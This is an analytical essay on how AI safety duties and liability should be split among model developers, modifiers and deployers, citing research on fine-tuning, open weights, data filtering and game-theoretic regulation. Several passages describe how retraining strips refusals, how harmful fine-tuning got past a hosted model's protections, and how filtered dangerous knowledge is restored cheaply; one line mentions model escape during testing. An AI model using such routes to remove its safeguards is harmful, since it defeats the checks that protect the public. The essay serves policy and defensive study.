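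Developers and deployers need to keep exchanging information about faults that appear after release. Teichmann proposes standard contract clauses, like those in data protection law, that would oblige developers to warn customers of newly discovered risks and help fix them. He also wants developers of the most capable models to keep track of major deployments so that they know whom to warn. Meyers and colleagues would go further and require everyone in the chain to share what others need to resolve an incident, with a common reporting system across industries. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind their paper, and large suppliers may well prefer its flexible principles to fixed roles. But a duty to share information about incidents would bind those companies too, and when the maker of one medical product found a fault, the other twenty makers would learn of it.

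## Whether upstream safeguards survive modification and open release

A developer is the cheapest cost avoider only if its precautions still work once other people hold the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the developer spent $2 million on a fix that removed 60 percent of $10 million in expected harm. Suppose some deployers retrain their copies of the model and undo the fix. If every deployment carries the same risk, the fix still pays for itself until two thirds of deployers have undone it. But if most of the harm comes from 100 risky deployments and those deployers undo the fix, it prevents only $1.2 million of harm, less than its cost, even though it still works in the other 900.

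The people who most want a dangerous answer have the most reason to remove the safeguards that prevent it. A software firm that fine-tunes a model on medical letters has no such motive, but Williams and colleagues report that further training can weaken a model's built-in refusals even when nobody intends it.

### Control after release

The developer of a hosted model can back up the model's refusals with filters on its own computers, where customers can't remove them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards built into it, and these may be weak to begin with. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. The closed American models in the comparison were tested with their outer safeguards switched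 off, but TechInformed pointed out that the public versions keep them on.

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service can also vet its customers, limit how much training they do and test the result. These checks can fail, and Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got harmful training past the protections on a hosted version of GPT-4. But the altered model stayed on the developer's computers, so the developer could still withdraw access.

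After an open release, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or recall the copies that others hold. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can't reliably label the images or text the model produces, because users can remove the labels. They therefore want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before an open release than before a hosted one. Their advice has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

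They also argue against exaggerating the danger, because running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the added risk of misuse. Open weights also have a safety benefit, since outside researchers can examine the model for faults.

### Removing knowledge before training

If refusals are too easy to remove, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For some of the models, the researchers first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 10 percent of the documents.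 In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training.

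Retraining the models on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added after training, but it did not bring back the knowledge that had been filtered out. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on medical letters is therefore unlikely to restore its knowledge of weapons by accident.

But filtering has limits. The filtered models could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer, although O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can find the passage may gain little from the model. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. In other research, models trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend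 on particular facts. Much of what worries a hospital is also behaviour, such as a model turning a patient's hypothetical remark into a diagnosis, which a developer couldn't prevent by deleting a set of documents.

Three hundred million tokens is also not very much text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to retrain a model a little could probably retrain it a lot. They expected the main obstacle to be getting the text, since the relatively harmless collection they used, together with related collections and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, the filter's strength depends largely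 on how hard the missing information is to find elsewhere.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave, without data on viral proteins. The largest models, at up to 3 billion parameters, lost the most ability with viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. But retraining on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost ability for about $80 or less. The experiment supplied the data that O'Brien and colleagues thought would be hard to get, so it shows how little protection remains once someone has that data.

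Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little of its knowledge of biology. Teaching it medicine took 13 times as much text as reteaching a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through "unlearning", a technique meant to erase knowledge after training.

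In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also used some of them at intervals throughout training to push the model away from medical knowledge. Restoring performance on medical text then took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone for a model of about 1 billion parameters, compared with three times as much for their smallest model. The increase with model size is promising, but the larger model still needed only about 2.1 million tokens of retraining, or roughly 0.01% of the text in its original training.

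These experiments don't allow a direct ranking of the methods, because the researchers removed different knowledge and used different standards to judge when it had returned. Successfully removing all medical knowledge would also make a model useless to a hospital. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats resistance to harmful retraining as an unsolved problem.

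### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried removing data from the training set of a model about 400 times larger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the model in October 2026. Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws gave the following results.

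| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57 percentage points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by less than 10 points, or about a sixth.

One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing material from that later training couldn't erase what the base had already learned, so this was much weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Another reason may be that finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as repairing one. Moonshot wanted a model that programs well, and its model nearly matched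 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. The scores can't show which reason mattered more. But if the second is important, a law requiring developers to remove dangerous data would do more to limit weapons that depend on rare facts than to limit hacking.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and the removal kept its model's score below DeepSeek's. But one developer can achieve little alone, because an attacker can download the DeepSeek model instead. The test measured the model as Moonshot released it, so a regulator can't use the result to judge how many of the lost points retraining would recover.

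### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues compared the options for lawmakers in March 2025, before any of these experiments appeared. Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to register, test the changed model, repair weakened safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But the law would cover many more parties, and small firms would find compliance especially expensive. Some might give up modifying models, and others might ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check.

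The second option is to make upstream developers limit risky modifications. The law could require them to investigate how others might alter a model, leave a margin of safety, vet customers and block some kinds of training. This would confine the law to a few companies and build on what several already do. However, it might leave a regulator powerless against the party that made the dangerous change. If the rule bound only the main company, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training. Cautious developers might ban harmless changes or keep more of their customers' data than they need. Many of the measures would also be impractical for open models. Whether the duty falls on developers or modifiers, they may be unable to foresee all of a modification's effects.

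Instead of writing new rules, lawmakers could also clarify how tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful harm) applies to modifiers, or issue voluntary guidance. Both are cheap, and tort law can deal with dangers nobody predicted. But victims would struggle to prove what a modifier did wrong, courts adapt slowly, and many small firms lack the resources to follow guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance immediately and requiring upstream developers, in any law that regulates them, to address the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only if those measures proved insufficient and modified models caused enough harm. This approach sensibly avoids burdening thousands of harmless firms, but it depends on noticing the harm. They found surprisingly few verified cases, which they suggested might be because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular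 modification. If so, the small number of cases is weak evidence that modification is safe.

Williams and colleagues also sketched whom the later duties should cover. The duties would apply to anyone who altered a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register, and either show that their changes created no unacceptable risk or add protections. Experiments since then support this focus on safeguards. Restoring the knowledge that Glarou and Jaggi suppressed took a tiny fraction of the original training, far below the one third that the European Commission treats as a sign of a new model. Williams and colleagues would treat heavy use of computation as a warning sign, but their rule could cover a modifier who used little.

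This rule would work well for the software firm that fine-tunes a model on medical letters. The firm has the changed copy and knows its purpose, so it can test for lost safeguards more easily than a developer that may not know the copy exists. But a person who removes safeguards to prepare an attack won't register, and if the weights are public, the developer's last chance to prevent the attack was before it published them.

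An upstream duty for open models therefore has to apply before release, and it should cover what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. If an attacker can restore dangerous knowledge for $80, the developer can test for that at the same cost. The test would cost more for a model the size of Kimi's, but Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent of the original training. A developer whose safeguards failed could still offer the model as a hosted service. A hospital that needed to keep its recordings on site would then have to choose a different model, but that model would probably suit its purpose just as well, since summarising a consultation doesn't require the ability to break into computers.

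## How a duty on one layer changes what the other layer does

A developer may build weaker safeguards when the law makes someone else responsible for the finished product, even if nobody tampers with those safeguards. Suppose a regulator requires the firm behind a hospital's note-taking assistant to keep errors below one note in 200. The firm has to meet that target whether the model it rents is good or mediocre. The developer may therefore spend less on accuracy, expecting the firm to reduce the errors itself.

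Researchers have used game theory to study how a safety duty on developers or deployers changes what the other group does. Game theory is a way to predict what each party will do if it expects the others to act in their own interest.

### A developer, a specialist and a regulator

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between two firms. A developer builds a general model, and a "specialist" adapts it for one use, as an integrator or a downstream modifier would. A regulator moves first and may set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both. The developer then decides how safe to make the model. The specialist sees the result, decides how much safety to add, and sells the product. The firms share the revenue in fixed proportions, and both earn nothing if either declines to take part.

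Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to *x*, and the specialist raises it further to *y*. The product earns *r* for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share *δ* of that revenue. The firms' profits are:

- developer: *δry − c₀x²*
- specialist: *(1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²*

The constants *c₀* and *c₁* set how expensive safety is for each firm. The formulas square each firm's contribution, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

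In a simple example, *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. The specialist moves last, so we solve for its decision first. Whatever the developer has done, each unit of safety the specialist adds brings it half a unit of revenue, so it adds safety until its marginal cost reaches 0.5, which happens at 0.25 units. The developer can predict this and also receives half a unit of revenue for each unit it adds, so it adds 0.25 too. The product's safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

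If the developer did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125, so the developer has a good reason to contribute.

A minimum of 0.49 for the finished product removes that reason, even though the firms already exceed it. If the developer does nothing, the specialist now has to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist then spends nearly all its revenue on safety and earns 0.0049, which is still better than abandoning the product. The developer still collects half the revenue and spends nothing, so its profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, an effect Laufer and colleagues call "backfiring".

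The table compares this rule with three others, using the paper's formulas and an equal split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
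| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

Without regulation, both firms invest too little, because each pays the full cost of its own effort but collects only half of what that effort earns. (Paying for harm in fixed shares weakens the incentive to take care in the same way.) Both would earn more if each added 0.5, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the full 0.5. Setting a minimum for each firm prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, though a company may also ask for rules that it expects to hurt its rivals more than itself.

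A minimum of 0.5 imposed only on the developer raises safety to 0.75, since the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25. But it cuts the developer's profit by a third and raises the specialist's by two thirds. A developer would therefore probably oppose such a rule unless its customers faced one too.

A strict downstream minimum doesn't reduce safety. If the product has to reach a safety level of 1, the developer must contribute about 0.29, or the specialist will give up. Safety is as high as it is with minimums on both layers, but the developer takes all the profit, so a real software firm in the specialist's position might well leave the market.

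### How general the effect is

A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but a weaker rule does more damage in this example. The developer gains from doing nothing once the required level passes 0.375, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter, from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 raises safety. To avoid the harmful range, a regulator would have to know how safe the product would have been without a rule, which is hard to find out.

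Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum of this kind exists for any positive values of *r*, *c₀* and *c₁*, and for any division of the revenue that leaves both firms a share. Their June 2025 revision lets the firms choose the product's performance as well as its safety. They found that the result still holds if each firm would invest in both without regulation. Whether a firm would do so depends on how much improving one raises the cost of improving the other. For example, suppose adding *p* of performance and *s* of safety costs a firm *p² + s² + 2kps*, and customers value the two equally. The result holds if *k* is between −1 and 1. With a higher *k*, pursuing both is so expensive that the firm would choose one, and with a lower *k*, some combinations would have a negative cost.

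A weak rule cannot reduce safety if firms would have provided none without it. This limits how far the result applies to some of the most serious hazards. A hospital will pay more for accurate notes, but few customers will pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a power station.

Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser could bargain their way out of such a problem, but these firms can bargain only over shares of the revenue and can't make binding promises about safety. In the first version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose a new split after learning of the 0.49 minimum, to maximise their combined profit. The developer's share rises to about 88 percent. It then invests 0.245, almost as much as before, and earns about 0.37, while the specialist only breaks even. Final safety is again 0.49. Renegotiation therefore stops the developer from abandoning safety,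 but the product still ends up slightly less safe. For the revision, they simulated 49,686 games and tried three ways of reaching a bargain. Under each, at least one combination of rules backfired.

In this model, rules that bind only the developer never backfire, but a weak upstream rule combined with a weak downstream one can. If the developer must reach 0.1 and the product 0.4, then under the equal-split formulas the developer does just the required 0.1 and the product reaches only 0.4. An upstream minimum of 0.25 rules out backfiring, because the specialist always adds at least another 0.25. The developer would reach 0.25 even without regulation. An upstream duty can therefore be valuable even if it only requires what developers already do, because it stops them from doing less once their customers are regulated.

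### Where the model stops fitting

The model treats the two firms' safety work as interchangeable, which is roughly right for some hazards. If an AI model often gets drug doses wrong, the firm that makes the note-taking assistant can add warnings about unusual doses. But that firm can't search the training data for strangers' personal details. If a law required that the assistant never leak such details, a developer that neglected the problem would leave its customer unable to comply and could lose the sale. A developer can therefore shift work downstream only for hazards that both firms can reduce.

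In the model, both firms also know exactly how safe the product is, the specialist has no special insight into who will use it, and there is only one developer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compared downstream rules to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. As he says, the suppliers might relax their own checks, but a restaurant that keeps finding bad meat can buy from someone else, and a software firm can sometimes switch to another AI model. Competition between developers would probably weaken the effect, though less so for a firm that has spent months building its product around one AI model.

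The effect of a downstream duty also depends on whether it applies to the finished product or to the specialist's own contribution. In the model, the minimum applies to the finished product, so the specialist has to do whatever the developer leaves undone. If the law instead required the specialist to add at least 0.3 to whatever it received, the developer would gain nothing by cutting back, because the specialist wouldn't fill the gap. The developer would still add 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.55. A limit on errors in the finished notes works like the first rule, while a requirement that a doctor approve every note is closer to the second. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include both accuracy and human oversight, so the model supports no single conclusion about them.

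The Act sets no minimum level of safety for developers whose models fall below its systemic-risk threshold. Once the requirements for recruitment tools apply, a tool built on one of these smaller models will come fairly close to the situation that Laufer and colleagues warn about. The information that developers must provide may at least help their customers notice if a developer starts doing less work on safety.

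How much each party should do depends on its costs, so Laufer goes too far in arguing, in the same article, that debates about which single party is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point". If safety cost the specialist four times as much as it costs the developer, the two firms would profit most if the developer contributed 0.5 and the specialist 0.125. Laufer is more cautious about applying the results, and stresses that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The numbers are invented, and the paper contains no data on what real developers spend when their customers face new rules.

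### Paying for false answers

Liability can also lead one party to rely on another. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether an AI system's developer or its operator, the expert who uses it, should compensate people harmed when the expert relies on a false answer from the system.

The expert could be a doctor choosing between an established, safe medicine and an operation that is worth more to the doctor but seriously harms some patients. The doctor can ask the AI system whether to operate. Its answer is right if the system is reliable in that case, and no better than a coin toss otherwise. The doctor can spend time checking the answer, which will catch some of the wrong ones. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much the developer has spent.

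If the doctor is liable, they have every reason to check when checking is worth the effort, and to operate only when the likely benefit justifies the risk. But the developer doesn't improve the system at all, because customers can't see the improvement and so won't pay for it, and because the doctor, rather than the developer, compensates the patients.

If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor can now follow the AI's advice and leave the developer to pay. A doctor with little reputation to lose will never check a favourable answer. The effects are harder to predict when the doctor has more reputation at stake. Some doctors will check more than they should. Others will avoid both the AI and the operation because they expect that they won't check and worry about damaging their reputation, even when operating after a proper check would have been better.

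De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the operator liable can be better only if it leads the operator to make worthwhile checks it would otherwise skip. Even then, which rule is better depends on how accurate the system already is. For one set of invented costs, operator liability does better under their formulas when the system's initial accuracy is between about 57 and 83 percent. Below that range, nobody would use the system. Above it, developer liability does better because fewer errors are left to catch and the developer has a reason to reduce them further.

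Those percentages can't guide a court, but the general pattern is plausible. As AI makes fewer mistakes, paying doctors to check every answer becomes harder to justify, and the best rule may change. But the worse the possible injury, the more accurate the system has to be before a doctor should stop checking.

Good checking can also make the developer less careful. If doctors catch 80 percent of false answers, each improvement to the system saves a liable developer only a fifth as much compensation as it would if they caught none. In some cases the developer will then invest less than it should, so a hospital that trains its doctors to check better could end up with a less accurate model.

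Fixed shares don't remove the conflict here either. A more promising rule makes the developer pay only if the doctor checked the answer. That gives the doctor a strong reason to check, although some doctors will do it just to escape liability. Courts would also need proof that the doctor checked, and sometimes proof of what the check revealed. A hospital's records can't show whether a doctor read a note, though they may show that the doctor opened it and pressed "approve" six seconds later.

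The case for developer liability depends largely on the assumption that deployers can't see how accurate the system is. If they could, the developer could charge more for a better system, and making the deployer liable would give both parties the right incentives. In practice, deployers can only partly judge accuracy, because they can test a product's output but not examine how the model was made. Better information for deployers therefore strengthens the argument for holding them liable.

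This assumption also explains much of the difference between the two models. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a safer product brings in more revenue, so each firm has some reason to work on safety even without regulation. An upstream minimum leaves the specialist's reason intact, so the specialist keeps adding 0.25, but developer liability removes much of the doctor's reason to check. A lawmaker worried about careless hospitals could require minimum safety from the developer and leave the hospital liable for errors that a reasonable check would have caught. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay in full, and accept that preventive rules may be needed where one can't.

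### Competition among downstream firms

Neither model includes specialists competing for the same customers. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study a foundation-model provider that serves two competing firms. Both firms fine-tune the model on the provider's computers, using data they prepared themselves, and then sell products such as legal assistants.

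Qian and colleagues study whether consumers get good value, not safety duties, but their results show how a rule aimed at one layer can have unexpected effects. Policies that make the two downstream firms compete harder on price also leave each firm with less to gain from fine-tuning, so the products may get worse. Such policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Policies that make firms compete harder on quality, for instance by stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do, always help consumers, though they reduce the downstream firms' profits and increase the provider's.

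Safety duties could affect margins in a similar way. If a new duty removes most of the profit from a medical product, the firm that makes it may spend less on adapting the AI to medicine, including on work that would have made it safer. But quality in this model covers much more than safety, so the results don't show how large the effect on safety would be.

### How contracts assign risk

In principle, a developer and its customer could solve some of these problems by contract. The two firms in Laufer and colleagues' example could each add 0.5 without a regulator if they could write down what each had to do and a court could enforce it. There is little evidence on what real contracts contain, and much of it comes from lawyers and commentators.

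De Chiara and colleagues note that some developers disclaim responsibility for errors and tell users to verify the output. Such terms may shift some legal risk to the customer, though EU law limits how far a contract can do this for defective products. In 2023, Microsoft instead promised to protect paying customers if they were sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to avoiding infringement, since it will pay for any failure. That reasoning would apply equally to medical errors, but Microsoft's promise covers only copyright.

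The one broad count of AI vendors' contract terms concerns data. Blake (2026), in *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%*, reports a March 2025 study in which the contract-analysis company TermScout found that 92 percent of AI vendors' contracts claimed more rights over customers' data than the service required. This suggests that vendors usually write the terms in their own favour, but it is only indirect evidence about who pays when a product injures someone.

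Walter (2026), a lawyer who advises start-ups, warns in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* that a company can spend months building its work around an AI tool and have little contractual protection if the provider replaces the model or changes the terms. He advises customers to negotiate a notice period, continued use of the old version during a transition, and the right to leave if a change seriously affects their business. He gives no figures on how many contracts lack these protections.

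The US federal government has obtained better terms. Since 19 October 2026, a procurement clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has provided for notice of model changes, access to the replacement model, and tests that the buyer runs itself. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that customers need a chance to try the new model as well as notice of the change. The clause is still provisional, with formal rulemaking to follow, and the industry resisted an earlier draft.

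A hospital with similar rights could run the old and new models on the same recorded consultations and refuse a replacement that made more mistakes. The developer would then have a reason to keep its model accurate even if the hospital bore all the liability. Zava recommends the clause's structure to private customers but doesn't assume they have the GSA's bargaining power. A firm with a dozen employees that rents a model on standard terms would probably get these rights only if the law gave them to every customer.

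## How many parties a rule must reach

A legal right for every customer is easier to enforce when only a few companies have to honour it. In a few weeks, a regulator could read the standard contracts of the dozen or so companies that train the largest models, but checking that thousands of hospitals and banks had tested each new version of a model would take years. This gives lawmakers a reason to put duties on developers even when developers are no better than their customers at preventing a particular harm. The general letter of 2023, which Marcus reprinted in part, contrasts fewer than 20 developers with thousands of potential deployers in the EU.

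### What a regulator gains from small numbers

Suppose a country has to choose between supervising 15 developers and 5,000 deployers. If compliance costs each developer $2 million and each deployer $20,000, the total is $30 million for developers and $100 million for deployers. An office with 100 inspectors could assign six to every developer, but if it supervised deployers instead, each inspector would have to cover 50 of them.

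Having fewer parties to regulate also makes penalties more credible. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. The office could investigate all 15 developers every year, but if it inspected 200 deployers a year, each could expect an inspection only once every 25 years. The other 14 developers will also hear about it when a regulator fines one of them.

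The fine still has to be large enough to deter violations. New York's new law on the most advanced models allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that companies may treat small fines as a cost of doing business. The EU can fine a foundation-model provider up to 3 percent of its annual revenue, which would be $600 million for the same company.

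European enforcement has so far moved faster upstream. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained its powers over foundation-model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Supervision of most other companies depends on national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高's article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Governments caused that delay, so it doesn't show that deployers are too numerous to supervise. But duties on deployers will have little effect in a country that has nobody to enforce them.

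Supervising deployers can also cost less than their number suggests. Regulators already inspect hospitals and banks, and could add questions about AI to those visits. Regulating upstream saves the most on supervision when no sector regulator visits the deployers, as with small recruitment agencies.

### Counting developers and models

The letter's figure was about right for the largest models. The research group Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models, through about mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only 12 developers made them. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold.

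These counts are rough because developers seldom disclose how much computation they used. Epoch had to infer many of its figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Corporate Europe Observatory's statement that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024 was probably wrong, since Epoch's list includes models that Google and Inflection had already announced.

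The number of models is also growing quickly. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. If developers continued to average just under three each, that would mean roughly 37 to 111 companies. There will probably be fewer, because the same companies keep releasing new models.

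The EU's lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content, already reach more companies than the letter's figure suggests. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in August and estimated that another 20 models lacked one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies that month how they were complying with copyright rules. The Commission wrote only to companies that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions, so the total number of companies covered must be higher. The AI Office therefore has dozens of companies to supervise, still a small fraction of those that deploy AI.

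### Taxing carbon at the refinery

Climate policy offers a precedent for regulating an industry at the stage with the fewest parties. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) proposed a US carbon tax on fuel suppliers instead of the people who burn the fuel. They calculated that the government could cover 80 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points. For oil, it would tax 146 refineries instead of 247 million vehicles. For natural gas, the country had almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93 percent of production. For coal, it would tax 1,438 mines.

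Metcalf and Weisbach gave two reasons why this would work. First, a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever someone burns it, so a tax on the fuel is as accurate as a tax on the exhaust. Second, the company that pays the tax need not bear its cost. If a refinery pays, the price of petrol rises, and the driver has the same reason to drive less as if she had paid the tax herself.

However, moving a rule upstream doesn't always reduce the number of parties it must reach. The country had 1,470 coal-burning generating units, almost the same as the number of coal mines. Metcalf and Weisbach preferred to tax the mines partly because mines also release methane, which the same taxpayer could then account for.

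Each further gain in coverage also costs more to administer. AMS Research's *Pro Growth Carbon Tax A Catalyst for Regulatory and Tax Reform* (2019), a paper in favour of such a tax, estimated that taxing about 2,300 taxpayers would cover 80 percent of emissions and taxing about 6,000 would cover close to 90 percent. That is about 29 taxpayers for each of the first 80 percentage points and about 370 for each of the next ten. Metcalf and Weisbach would keep extending the tax to more sources until the benefit of a little more coverage no longer exceeded the cost of administering it. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI by starting with developers, adding the sellers of recruitment tools or medical products if the harm prevented justified the extra supervision, and leaving out the makers of crossword apps.

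Metcalf and Weisbach noted that none of the carbon-pricing schemes then in operation charged fuel suppliers in this way, so the precedent was untried. The schemes tended instead to charge large industrial emitters such as power plants.

The main weakness in the comparison with AI is that the risk from a foundation model often depends on its use, as with the advice about ibuprofen in a kidney clinic, whereas a litre of petrol releases as much carbon in an ambulance as in a racing car. The carbon tax does need an exception for fuel that nobody burns, such as oil used in asphalt, but such exceptions are uncommon.

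A higher price is also a less useful signal for an AI customer than for a driver. A driver can respond to a petrol tax as intended, by burning less petrol. If a developer raises its prices to cover the harm its model does, a hospital has a reason to use the model less, when it might do better to use it just as much and check the notes more carefully.

Comparing the number of developers and deployers is more useful for hazards that vary little with the customer, such as the theft of a model or its escape during testing. Developers already control these hazards, which is a good reason to place the duties on them, and their small number makes those duties easier to put into practice.

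### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

Having few companies to regulate doesn't help a regulator if most of them are abroad. Of the 12 developers on Epoch's list, seven are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi, so only one is based in the EU.

In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conclude from this that most countries will find it easier to regulate deployers than developers. A hospital or software firm has premises, staff and bank accounts in the country, so the government doesn't need another state's help to punish it. Only a few states are powerful enough to enforce digital rules abroad. But Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't reduce every risk, and they advise smaller countries to influence developers jointly through international technical standards.

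The EU is one of the few jurisdictions with considerable leverage over companies that host their own models, because developers want to sell to its 27 countries. It has much less leverage over a foreign developer that gives its model away, earns nothing in Europe and has no office there, because it may be unable to collect a fine. According to the preamble to the AI Act, in the copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, compliance may be harder to secure after an open release, so it is important to tell the AI Office about such models early.

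The United States has most of the leading developers, but its companies increasingly use foreign models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The Record's story on the report gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would restrict the organisations that use the models, and Washington can reach them more easily than it can reach the Chinese developers.

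A carbon tax can cover imports because fuel has to enter the country somewhere. Metcalf and Weisbach counted only 55 places where natural gas could cross the American border, all already under federal regulation. But anyone can download an AI model from anywhere. The closest equivalent to a border crossing is a cloud platform that hosts foreign models for its customers. A duty on those platforms would cover a software firm that rents a Chinese model from one of them, but not a firm that runs its own copy.

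How much foreign models weaken an American rule depends partly on how good they are. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A rule that made only American developers limit what their models could do for hackers might delay the danger by only about half a year. That would still be useful if software companies spent the time repairing flaws. The gap matters less for a duty to contain dangerous tests, because a Chinese company's release doesn't undo the benefit of stopping an American model from breaking into someone's computers during a test.

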